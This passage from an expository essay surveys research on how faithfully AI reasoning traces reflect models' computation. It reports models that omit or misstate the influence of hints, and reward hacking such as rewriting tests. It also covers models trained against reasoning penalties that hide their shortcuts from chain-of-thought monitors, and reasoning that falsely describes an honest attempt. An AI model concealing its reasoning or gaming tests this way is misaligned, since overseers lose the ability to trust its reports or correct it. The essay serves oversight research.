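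*Thought Anchors* (2025) applied this method to two models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty, such as a decision to check an earlier result, mattered more than those that did a calculation or recalled a fact. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) also found some evidence inside the network, where a model's internal states differed according to the kind of step it was writing.

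The plan a model writes down can affect its answer, so the text isn't only a ritual. Its sentences do some of what Frankish describes in the person deciding about a party, where each sentence helps to produce the next. But a good plan can also lead to the right answer through a faulty calculation, so a right answer doesn't show that the steps are valid. The disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. Much of this text counts as reasoning if each step only has to influence later ones, but it often doesn't if the steps must form a valid argument.

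### Limits of changing the text

An experimenter may insert a sentence that the agent would never have written. *Thought Branches* found that edits made by hand had little effect, while alternative sentences that the model generated itself had more. So if an edit doesn't change what the agent does, the agent may have ignored the new sentence because it was out of place.

Strange text can also change an agent's actions when it has no meaning for the agent to follow. Gibberish changed DeepThinkVLA's gripper commands about 22% of the time. Even when Trinh and colleagues put the original text back at one point in a task, their procedure duplicated the markers around it, and the policy's next movement changed slightly. Manalu and colleagues' comparison with a paraphrase helps control for such effects, because the paraphrase goes through the same procedure as the other changes.

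An agent may also correct an experimenter's change to its text. Suppose the experimenter changes "fetch the red key" to "fetch the blue key", and the agent then writes "but the red key fits the lock" and fetches the red one. The change seems to have had no effect, but the agent may have relied on the sentence it added. *Thought Branches* found that ideas often reappear after researchers remove them, and proposes measuring an idea's effect when it is absent from the whole trace. An experimenter could instead make the agent act immediately after the change, but then it couldn't reconsider as it normally would.

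Finally, words can affect an action without working through their ordinary meaning. If the blue key was nearly always on the right during training, the agent may have learned to go right whenever its text contains "blue". Changing "red" to "blue" would then make it fetch the blue key, as a reader would expect. To test whether the agent was following the word's meaning, the experimenter would have to put the blue key on the left. Trinh and colleagues watched five episodes of one task in which they had changed the names in the robot's text. In the two that failed, the robot went for the object that the changed text named, as a person following those words would have done. Two failures on a single task are too few to rule out that the robot was responding to something much simpler than the meaning of the words.

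## What an agent must write down and what it can compute without words

Changing an agent's text shows whether the words affect a particular action. For some tasks, we can also tell beforehand that an agent has to write something, because the whole calculation won't fit into one forward pass. This gives us some reason to expect part of the reasoning to be in the trace. But the necessary part can be small, and many tasks need no writing at all.

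### Why some tasks need written steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that send every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one below. A calculation step that needs the result of another has to happen in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be within a forward pass. Independent steps are much less limited, because a layer can do thousands of them at once.

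Later tokens can use the internal states of earlier ones, but this doesn't remove the limit on sequential steps. A layer can read only what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so a result can pass to higher layers, including those of later tokens, but never to lower ones. To use the result in lower layers, the network must write it as a token. The token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so that pass can start from a result that took the whole previous pass to compute.

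Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a precise version of this argument. They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Their transformer has a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, while the length of the input, $n$, can grow. If it has to answer at once, it can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve. Such circuits can't even tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. If the transformer first writes $T(n)$ tokens, where $T$ is a polynomial, it can solve anything that a circuit with $T(n)$ gates can solve:

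$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n)]$$

In the proof, the transformer works through the circuit one gate at a time. It writes down each gate's value and looks it up when a later gate takes it as input. The vectors that represent tokens also have to grow, but only in proportion to $\log n$.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the amount a transformer writes affects what it can compute. They start from TC⁰, a class slightly larger than AC⁰ that also allows majority-vote gates.

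| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| About $n$ | At least everything a finite-state machine can do |
| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

These results assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that writing is enough also assumes an idealised attention mechanism, which averages evenly over the tokens it selects, and a small change in how the network rescales its activations. The proof that writing is necessary depends on conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists accept.

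All of these theorems concern what some choice of parameters would make possible as inputs become very long. They don't show what a model will learn or how much a particular model can do in one pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview published in August 2026, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine long sequences of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, the models were right about 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With written steps, they could do the task. In a third version, the models had to predict the intermediate results during training but could not read them back, and this was not enough for them to do the task. The extra information during training therefore can't explain the improvement, and the models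 needed to reuse what they had written.

### Twelve cup swaps

A shuffling game with cups is a familiar version of this task. A ball is under one of five cups, and someone keeps swapping two of the cups. Suppose that a model can follow four swaps in one pass. To follow twelve, it needs three passes. The first ends with the ball's position after the fourth swap, which the model writes down. The second starts from there and ends with the position after the eighth, and the third gives the answer. In general, a model that can follow $k$ swaps in a pass needs this many written positions to follow $n$ swaps:

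$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{k} \right\rceil - 1$$

A game of twelve swaps has eleven intermediate positions, and the model has to write only two of them. If the model makes a mistake at the sixth swap, someone who reads "third cup, then first cup" can find out that something went wrong between the fourth swap and the eighth, but not at which swap.

A model must therefore write down the intermediate results it cannot do without, but its text may still leave out other parts of its reasoning. As models improve, they need to write less. In a task with twelve swaps, a model that can follow six in a pass needs to write one intermediate position, and a model that can follow all twelve needs to write none. Either model might still write all eleven intermediate positions, but we could not then infer from necessity that it used them.

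In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to track four objects through a series of swaps. Without written reasoning, gemma-4-26b began to fail at three swaps, although it could still identify the last swap. Dai and Fan also tested thirteen models that can answer with or without reasoning. Twelve could follow more swaps with reasoning, and the median model could follow 4.6 times as many.

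### How much fits between two tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure how much a model could do between one readable point and the next. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is

$$\max_{u}\;\min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here $u$ is a readable point, such as a written token, $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $u$ from the readable points before it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The minimum over circuits keeps a network from counting as deeper just because it computes something simple in a roundabout way.

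Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but the depth of any circuit that works is an upper bound on the minimum. Google's open models Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 27B have bounds of 4,490 and 11,662. These figures count elementary operations such as a single addition, so they can't be converted into a number of cup swaps or inferences. They are more useful for comparing designs. Doubling the text's length adds only 20 to the bound for the 27B model, whereas the depth of a recurrent network, which passes its internal state directly from each token to the next, grows with every token.

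*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) applies a related measure to models with public parameters. The measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, so better performance has not come mainly from greater depth. A new design could change this quickly. DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text over up to 48 steps instead of writing one token at a time. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the bound on its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the unfinished drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if people can read them. The robots that reason in "continuous thoughts" instead of words raise the same problem.

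### Computing behind a row of dots

Even when a model has to run several passes, the tokens it writes need not mean anything. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer, with 34 million parameters, to say whether a list of digit strings contains three whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. The model did this perfectly when a row of dots came between the list and the answer, but poorly when it had to answer at once.

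The dots give the network more positions where it can compute. At each dot, one layer can add a different pair of items, and the next can check whether a third item cancels their sum. The answer depends only on whether there is a match at any dot. This works because checking one pair doesn't require the result for another.

Dots don't help when each step depends on the one before. The dots are the same whatever the network has worked out, so they can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. If a model runs out of layers after the fourth cup swap, adding a hundred dots won't let it compute the fifth. A transformer with any polynomial number of dots can still only solve problems in TC⁰.

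Pfau and colleagues found it hard to teach a model to use dots. The model learned to do so only if its training also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning, were not enough. This helps explain why Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots in 2023.

### What newer models solve without writing

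Many newer models do benefit from such filler, without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions, and made them reply with only a number. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them. It solved 51% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300, and did equally well when the prompt instead contained 300 words of meaningless Latin or repeated the problem several times.

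With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the model solved 90.6% of the problems. It could solve about half as many without writing anything, and filler closed only a small part of the gap. Counting to 3,000 helped no more than counting to 300, which suggests that the model needed something other than more forward passes. The content of its reasoning therefore probably mattered for roughly 40% of the problems.

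In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that Opus 4.5 had an even chance of solving, without written reasoning, a problem that would take a strong high-school competitor about three and a half minutes. This figure had been doubling every nine months, and would be close to nine minutes by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. The human times are approximate because Opus 4.5 itself estimated them. Still, in a few minutes a person can think of several steps that a reader would want to know about.

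Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found similar effects in open models. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" It rose from 31% to 61% on systems of equations in which the model needs one unknown to find the next, so filler may appear to have added serial steps after all.

When the model answered at once, the intermediate values appeared in the network's internal states one after another, in successively higher layers. With dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over many dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The equations were apparently short enough to solve in one pass, and the dots made the model more likely to solve them correctly but did not enable it to solve longer ones.

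The model can also produce the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, a few examples and told it not to reason in words. It wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when the filler was a sequence of numbers. A reader of the trace would see only counting, with no work on the equations.

### Influences that go unmentioned

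If a model can do part of its work without words, something can affect its answer without being mentioned in its written reasoning. Researchers usually test for this by planting a hint in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used cues such as a suggested answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

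Young, who describes both studies, repeated the second one with twelve open reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young kept the cases in which a model switched to that answer and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. Overall, 69.7% did. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with their size, but it varied a great deal with the kind of hint:

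| What the hint said | Cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favoured it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gave it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of this comparison.

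Models seem to mention a hint more readily when it looks improper. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Perhaps a model mentions a hint because it is worth remarking on rather than because the answer depends on it.

These rates are less exact than they look. Models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. The reordering produced 186 switches in total, and if chance produced that many under every hint, it would explain more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row. A model would have been right not to mention the hint in those cases. The rates also depend heavily on the method of judging. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, but a second method, which searched for keywords first and used other models to judge unclear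 cases, gave 94.8% for the same answers. Chen and colleagues' figure is 39%, little more than half of Young's 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

A model's final reply reveals much less than its chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

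### Omission or false account

Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint doesn't make a chain of thought false, but this objection fits some models better than others. Given enough attempts, Gemma-3-4b-it nearly always mentioned the professor hint. The other two models they tested mentioned it within sixteen attempts on fewer than half of the questions.

A model may not always have a definite step to mention. *Thought Branches* raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. If so, the hint would affect the model much as position affected the shoppers who judged stockings, and the model's stated reasons could be faithful but incomplete.

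But some chains of thought probably give a false account. For the professor hint, Young's keyword method counted 97.3% of chains of thought as acknowledging the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only 53.9%. In many cases, the model seems to have mentioned the professor but written as though other reasoning had led it to the answer. Since Young selected cases in which the model switched to the professor's answer, that other reasoning was often not enough to produce it. To test this, an experimenter could keep the hint, change the stated reasons and see whether the answer changes.

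The distinction matters less for predicting a model's behavior, because either kind of account can mislead a reader about what the model will do without the hint.

### Accounts of a method the model did not use

A model can misdescribe its own method as well as the influence of an outside hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when it said that it had carried the one in adding 36 and 59. This case is weaker evidence against reading traces than it may seem, because the researchers asked for the explanation after the model had answered. The explanation took no part in the calculation, and the model could do the sum without writing any of it down. It was in much the same position as the children in Siegler and Stern's experiment.

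Text that comes before the answer can be just as misleading. Dai and Fan gave 205 models long rows of identical items and asked how many there were. Each model counted reliably up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Unlike with cup swaps, reasoning did not generally make this task easier. In the 77 models they tested with and without reasoning, the median change was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan think this is because the items all look the same. A model that writes "40" can't mark which item was the fortieth, so it can't continue the count from there.

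Dai and Fan then read the stored reasoning. One model that usually failed beyond 132 items was given a row of 198 to count. It began a tally, abandoned it at 93, and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. They conclude that the model already had the number and that the tally did not help find it.

Of 80 correct answers beyond the models' usual limits, 30 came with no actual counting in the text, so the evidence is more than a single answer that could have been luck. Among 697 wrong answers, 434 did not follow from the reasoning before them. One model wrote that it had checked its total of 36 several times, but it showed no count, and there were 37 items. Dai and Fan could also read a running count from the internal states of six open models, at least for shorter rows, so a model could plausibly arrive at the number without counting in words. However, some companies release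 only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a tally that the model did write.

Models can also fail to write down information that their internal states contain. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tested models on existing mathematics problems, most of which have no solution because they lack necessary information or contain contradictions. The models often wrote out solutions to the unsolvable ones anyway, even though a simple statistical test on their internal states could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems better than chance. This doesn't prove that a model knew a problem was unsolvable and concealed it, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

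### When the text is most informative

In most of these cases, the model could reach its answer without the text. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that text is most informative when the model can't. Their central claim, as quoted by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". If a task needs more serial steps than one pass allows, the model has to put some of the intermediate results in the text, and it would do the task worse if it hid them. Emmons and colleagues, cited by Brauer and colleagues, similarly argue that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks they can't do without a chain of thought.

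Planning is probably one of the tasks that require an agent to write down its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a classic problem in which an agent must choose a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. If widely believed conjectures are right, shallow circuits can't solve this problem in general, so a network would struggle to do much planning of this kind in one pass.

This argument is good and fits the evidence from cup swaps and competition mathematics. It gives a reader the most assurance about long, difficult plans and very little about short decisions. Decisions such as whether to trust a professor or which of two keys to fetch take few serial steps, so a model can make them before it writes anything. A long plan can contain many such decisions. The argument also requires only that the text contain the intermediate results, which need not be in ordinary language, and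 training can affect how a model expresses them.

A developer can get some idea of whether an agent needs to write to do a task by making it act without writing. If it does as well as before, it didn't need the text. If it does worse, it may have needed the text, but it may also be unused to acting without it. Greenblatt reduced this problem by first showing each model ten examples of immediate answers.

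Agents have another way to do without words that a model answering a mathematics question lacks. Each action changes what the agent observes next, and the new observation enters the network at the bottom layer, just as a written token does. Suppose the key agent has to get through twelve locked doors. It could write a plan for all twelve before it moves, or it could open the first door, look at what is behind it, and decide again. If it goes door by door, the open doors show how far it has got, as the two written positions do in the cup game, and it never has to write down where it is going.

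## How training and abbreviation change what an agent's words mean

Developers usually reward agents for results, so training favours any text that helps an agent succeed, whether or not a person could understand it. Training can therefore change what an agent's words mean. It can also shorten the text, which causes different problems for a reader.

### Why rewarding results does not fix the meaning of words

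Suppose both keys open the door, and the key agent earns more reward the sooner it gets through. At first it uses "red" as people do. But its choices are partly random, so it sometimes writes "fetch the red key" and picks up the blue one. When the blue key is nearer, this mistake saves time and earns extra reward. Training then makes both the sentence and the movement more likely in similar rooms. After training in many rooms, the agent may write "fetch the red key" and go to whichever key is nearer.

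Someone reading the agent's traces could take a long time to notice. The sentence still matches the action whenever the red key is the nearer one, and the agent gets through doors faster than before, so its score doesn't show that anything is wrong.

This kind of change is called semantic drift. Other people's use of a word helps prevent it. A child who said "red" to mean "nearer" would keep getting the wrong crayon from friends. Similarly, Colas and colleagues point out that an agent learns to attend to colour if people repeatedly ask it to grasp red objects. But if only the key agent uses its text, "red" can mean anything that helps it get through the door.

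### Two networks that share a language

Researchers were studying semantic drift before there were reasoning models. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked with latent language policies, in which one network, the instructor, writes instructions and another, the executor, turns them into actions. In their simplest example, the instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a button. The right button is red for the triangle and blue for the square. Training increases the expected reward,

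$$\sum_{o,\,m,\,a} p(o)\,I(m \mid o)\,E(a \mid m)\,R(o,a)$$

where $I$ and $E$ give the probabilities of the instructor's messages and the executor's actions. The reward $R$ depends on the observation $o$ and the action $a$, but not on the message $m$.

Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor names the right button, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor pushes the button the message names. The pair succeed if both use the words in the ordinary way or both reverse them, so their chance of success is

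$$\theta_I\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E)$$

This is 1 if both always use the ordinary meanings or both always reverse them. Jacob and colleagues proved that training leads to the reversed meanings whenever $\theta_I + \theta_E$ starts below 1. Suppose $\theta_E$ is 0.6 and $\theta_I$ is 0.3. The executor usually understands the words correctly, but the instructor misuses them more consistently than the executor understands them, so the executor gradually adapts to the instructor. By the end of training, the executor pushes blue whenever it reads "push red", and the pair never fail.

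Jacob and colleagues then added a second task, in which the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. Each task has its own instructor, but both tasks share one executor. If the two instructors start out alike, their effects on the executor cancel at first. Meanwhile, each instructor learns to send the words that make the executor push the right button for its own task. If the executor starts with a slight preference for the ordinary meanings, both instructors adopt them, which strengthens that preference. The meanings can't reverse, however badly the instructors begin.

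The same idea could help with the key agent. If "red" means "the nearer key", the agent can still get through doors, but it will fail at a second task such as putting the red key in a red box. But the proof covers only very simple agents, and the executor in it can't tell which task it is doing. A language model can usually tell from its input, so it could use "red" for the nearer key at doors and for the colour everywhere else.

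Jacob and colleagues also tested more realistic networks in a strategy game in which players build armies of units such as archers, spearmen and dragons. The networks learned first from 5,392 games in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out, and then from reward for winning. The reward stage raised their win rate against simple programmed opponents from 30.3% to 65.7%. Networks trained on three versions of the game that differed in unit strengths won 76.5% of games under the original rules.

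To measure drift, the researchers told the executor to build particular units and recorded what it built. They added up the proportion of wrong units for each unit type, so a total of 0 would mean that it always built what the instruction named. The total was 2.98 after training on one version of the game and 1.98 after training on three. Jacob and colleagues think some of the drift came from the game's rules. Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen tended to win more.

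In another test, they paired each executor with an instructor that had learned only from people and so used words in the ordinary way. With this instructor, the single-game executor won 48.4% of games and the three-game executor won 60.7%. This is weaker evidence, because the three-game executor was already better with its own instructor. Changing instructors lowered their win rates by similar amounts, 17.3 percentage points for the single-game executor and 15.8 for the three-game executor. After three times as much training, the drops were 27.7 and 23.4 points. This may mean that drift increases with training, although the executors had also lost instructors that had become better at strategy.

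Training on several versions of the game reduced drift with little downside and usually improved performance. But much of the drift remained, and readers could not have detected it from the wording. Every message was normal English because the instructor could only choose among the 500 instructions that people had used most often.

### Text that people cannot follow

Reasoning models generate their own wording, so training can also make their text look strange. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which it had trained mainly with rewards for correct answers, mixed languages within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the successor model, DeepSeek-R1. This made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. The drop may mean that mixing languages had been useful, or that any extra requirement would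 have made the task a little harder.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) studied fourteen reasoning models. The models other than Claude sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a readable answer. The reasoning became less legible on harder questions, where a model most needs to work through the problem in writing.

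It is unclear whether the illegible parts help the models answer correctly. When Jose made models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the models had been using the illegible parts, but the shorter text and the gaps in it could also have lowered accuracy. When Jose had models attempt the same questions repeatedly, legibility and accuracy were not correlated. If the illegible text were an efficient private language, one might expect the attempts that used more of it to be more accurate.

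Many models still write text that people can follow. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) had two people label 1,633 steps from the mathematical reasoning of seven open models, including DeepSeek-R1. Each label described a kind of thinking, such as remembering a fact, applying a procedure or evaluating a result. The two people agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could hardly have done so if the text had been gibberish. But people can agree on what a phrase means even when an agent uses it differently. They would probably agree about "build a swordsman", for example, though the executor in the strategy game might build a spearman in response.

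Readers can see that they shouldn't rely on illegible text, but they have no such sign when familiar words have taken on new meanings. A developer who only trains a model to write more clearly could therefore remove the visible signs of drift and leave the drift in place.

### Fewer words

Abbreviation can make text harder to follow even if every remaining word keeps its meaning. As children's private speech turns into inner speech, it gets shorter, partly because the children already know what they are talking about. For a similar reason, an agent that can still see the room could shorten "fetch the red key first, then open the door" to "red first" and eventually to "red".

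Someone who has only the trace won't know whether "red" refers to a key, a door or a warning light, but someone who can see the same room probably will. A recording of what the agent observed can therefore make up for much of the abbreviation. It doesn't help with drift in meaning, which abbreviation makes harder to notice. If "red" has come to mean "nearer", a longer note such as "fetch the red key, on the left" might reveal the change when the red key is on the right, whereas a note containing only "red" has no other details that could conflict with the word.

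Developers want shorter text because every token takes time and money to produce. In October 2026, the company BottleCap AI released a version of Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B that it had trained to write less. According to BottleCap AI's *ThinkingCap* (2026), the new version used 38.9% fewer reasoning tokens on average across twelve benchmarks, and its accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points. The share of responses in which the model got stuck repeating itself fell from 3.6% to 0.8%.

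The original model evidently didn't need much of what it wrote. Readers lose nothing when repetition is cut, and a shorter text may be easier to check. But accuracy is a poor measure of what else was removed. If a model changes its answer because of a hint, acknowledging the hint doesn't make the answer more accurate. Training that rewards short text and correct answers would therefore tend to remove the acknowledgement, even though it may be what a reader most needs.

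By contrast, LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026) reports that the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen has become easier to read, but that the model uses too many tokens as a result.

### From words to vectors

An agent can shorten its text until no words are left. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) describes MIMIC, a system that learns to imitate people and whose design draws on Vygotsky's account of condensation. During training, GPT-4o looks at recorded demonstrations, eight at a time, and writes first-person phrases that distinguish each one from the others. Another model converts each demonstration's phrases into a vector. A third network learns to produce similar vectors from recent camera images, and the policy learns to choose actions from the current observation and the vector.

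After training, the agent no longer needs to write anything. It produces a new vector at regular intervals and acts on each one until the next.

MIMIC performs better than the same kind of policy without a vector. When tuned for success, it raised the success rate from 66% to 80% on a task where a robot aligns a box, and from 49% to 61% on stacking two boxes. On the first task, a policy with a random vector also did better than one with no vector, so the descriptions don't explain all of the improvement. A random vector describes nothing, but it may help the policy commit to one way of doing the task. Vectors based on the descriptions worked better still, so the content of the descriptions probably helped too.

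People can turn words into MIMIC's vectors more easily than they can turn the vectors back into words. If a person describes how the robot should move, the software can turn the description into the first vector. GPT-4o rated how well the resulting movements matched such descriptions, and the average scores were around 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o had also written the descriptions, so people's judgements would have been better evidence. Trivedi and colleagues say that the relation between the vectors and their meaning "remains opaque". A researcher can look for descriptions whose vectors are similar, but this recovers only part of the meaning.

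A person whose inner speech is just the word "interview" can usually explain what it stands for, but MIMIC has no component trained to turn its vectors back into sentences. Even a perfect translation would be limited as a record of reasoning, because GPT-4o wrote the original descriptions by guessing people's thoughts from their movements alone.

Language models can also reason in vectors. Normally, a model has to choose a token before it can send a result back to its bottom layer. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) removed this step and used the vector from the top of the network as the next input. This vector can contain information about several possible next steps at once, whereas a token identifies one item from a fixed vocabulary.

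GPT-2, an old and small language model, got 34.1% of grade-school math problems right when it reasoned in vectors, 42.9% when it reasoned in words and 16.5% when it answered immediately. On a logic task that required searching many possible routes, it scored 97.0% with vectors and 77.5% with words. Vectors therefore seem most useful when a model has to keep several possibilities open, which is also when a reader would most like to know which ones it considered.

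When the key agent's sentence is shortened to "red", a reader still has a word to interpret. Once a vector replaces that word, the reader has only numbers and would need methods for studying internal states to find out whether they relate to colour.

### When developers grade the text itself

Developers could try to prevent all this by grading the text as well as the result, penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions something it shouldn't do. One example is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as by rewriting a program's tests instead of fixing the program. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers report that reading the chain of thought revealed that one of the company's most advanced models was reward hacking while repairing code.

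A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by leaving out the incriminating words. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and Google released no model from it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

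The 61% fall measures how often the terms appeared, not how many shortcuts the model mentioned. If the number of reward hacks rose by the same 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On this rough estimate, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but wrote much less about them. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

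In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned reward hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

How easily a model responds to such a penalty may depend on how well it can control its reasoning text. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability that did not exist when Google released the model.

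### Pressure from other parts of training

Training can change a model's reasoning even when the grader never sees it. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments on simple tasks in which researchers penalised a model for saying in its final output that it had cheated. The model also stopped saying so in its chain of thought, which no one had graded. The same network writes both, so what it learns about writing one can affect how it writes the other.

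Another common precaution, the KL penalty, can make a model's reasoning easier to read but less truthful. It discourages the model from moving too far from the probabilities it gave to each token before reinforcement learning, which should help keep its language normal. But *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with this penalty learned to reward hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. One likely explanation is that the original model would have written about an honest attempt. Keeping that text and changing only the final program would earn the reward while staying close to the original probabilities.

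The penalty may therefore leave words with their ordinary meanings while making the account as a whole false. The model could describe solving the problem, using each word in its normal sense, when it actually did something else.

### Training models to mention what affects them

Developers can limit these pressures without removing them all. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes training a model first on examples that include written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes. This was meant to avoid teaching the model to trick whatever grades its reasoning, though the speaker acknowledges that the first stage still puts some pressure on the text.

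That first stage can also encourage openness. Turpin and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model on examples that acknowledged the influence of hints, such as a professor's opinion. They then used reinforcement learning in which different hints pointed to wrong answers that earned a high reward. Afterwards, the model followed a hint without saying so in 6% of its responses, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage.

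The training made the model's reward hacking visible but didn't stop it. The model acknowledged the influence of hints 8% of the time before the first stage, 43% after it and 94% after reinforcement learning. Rewarding results therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's text less open, if the model has already learned to mention what affects it and the reward doesn't discourage this.

Teaching a model to mention hints is easier than teaching it to recognise when a hint has affected its answer. A model that attributed every answer to the professor's hint would never follow the hint without mentioning it, but its statements would be false whenever it would have given the same answer anyway. An experimenter could test for this by removing the hint to see whether the answer changes, then checking whether the model acknowledges the hint mainly in those cases. The key agent could pass a similar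 test for the sign that reads "use red" and still use "red" to mean "the nearer key", because learning to mention an influence doesn't determine what the agent's other words mean.

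## Checking an agent's words against its internal states

If "red" has come to mean "the nearer key", researchers can't tell from the key agent's text. They could find out by moving the keys, but they would first have to suspect that distance mattered. When Siegler and Stern studied children's arithmetic, they could compare what the children said with how long they took. For an artificial agent, researchers can compare the text with the network's internal states, which may contain information about distance even when the text mentions only colour.

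An agent's internal state is hard to read because it is a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods for turning these numbers into words.

### Words a model is disposed to write

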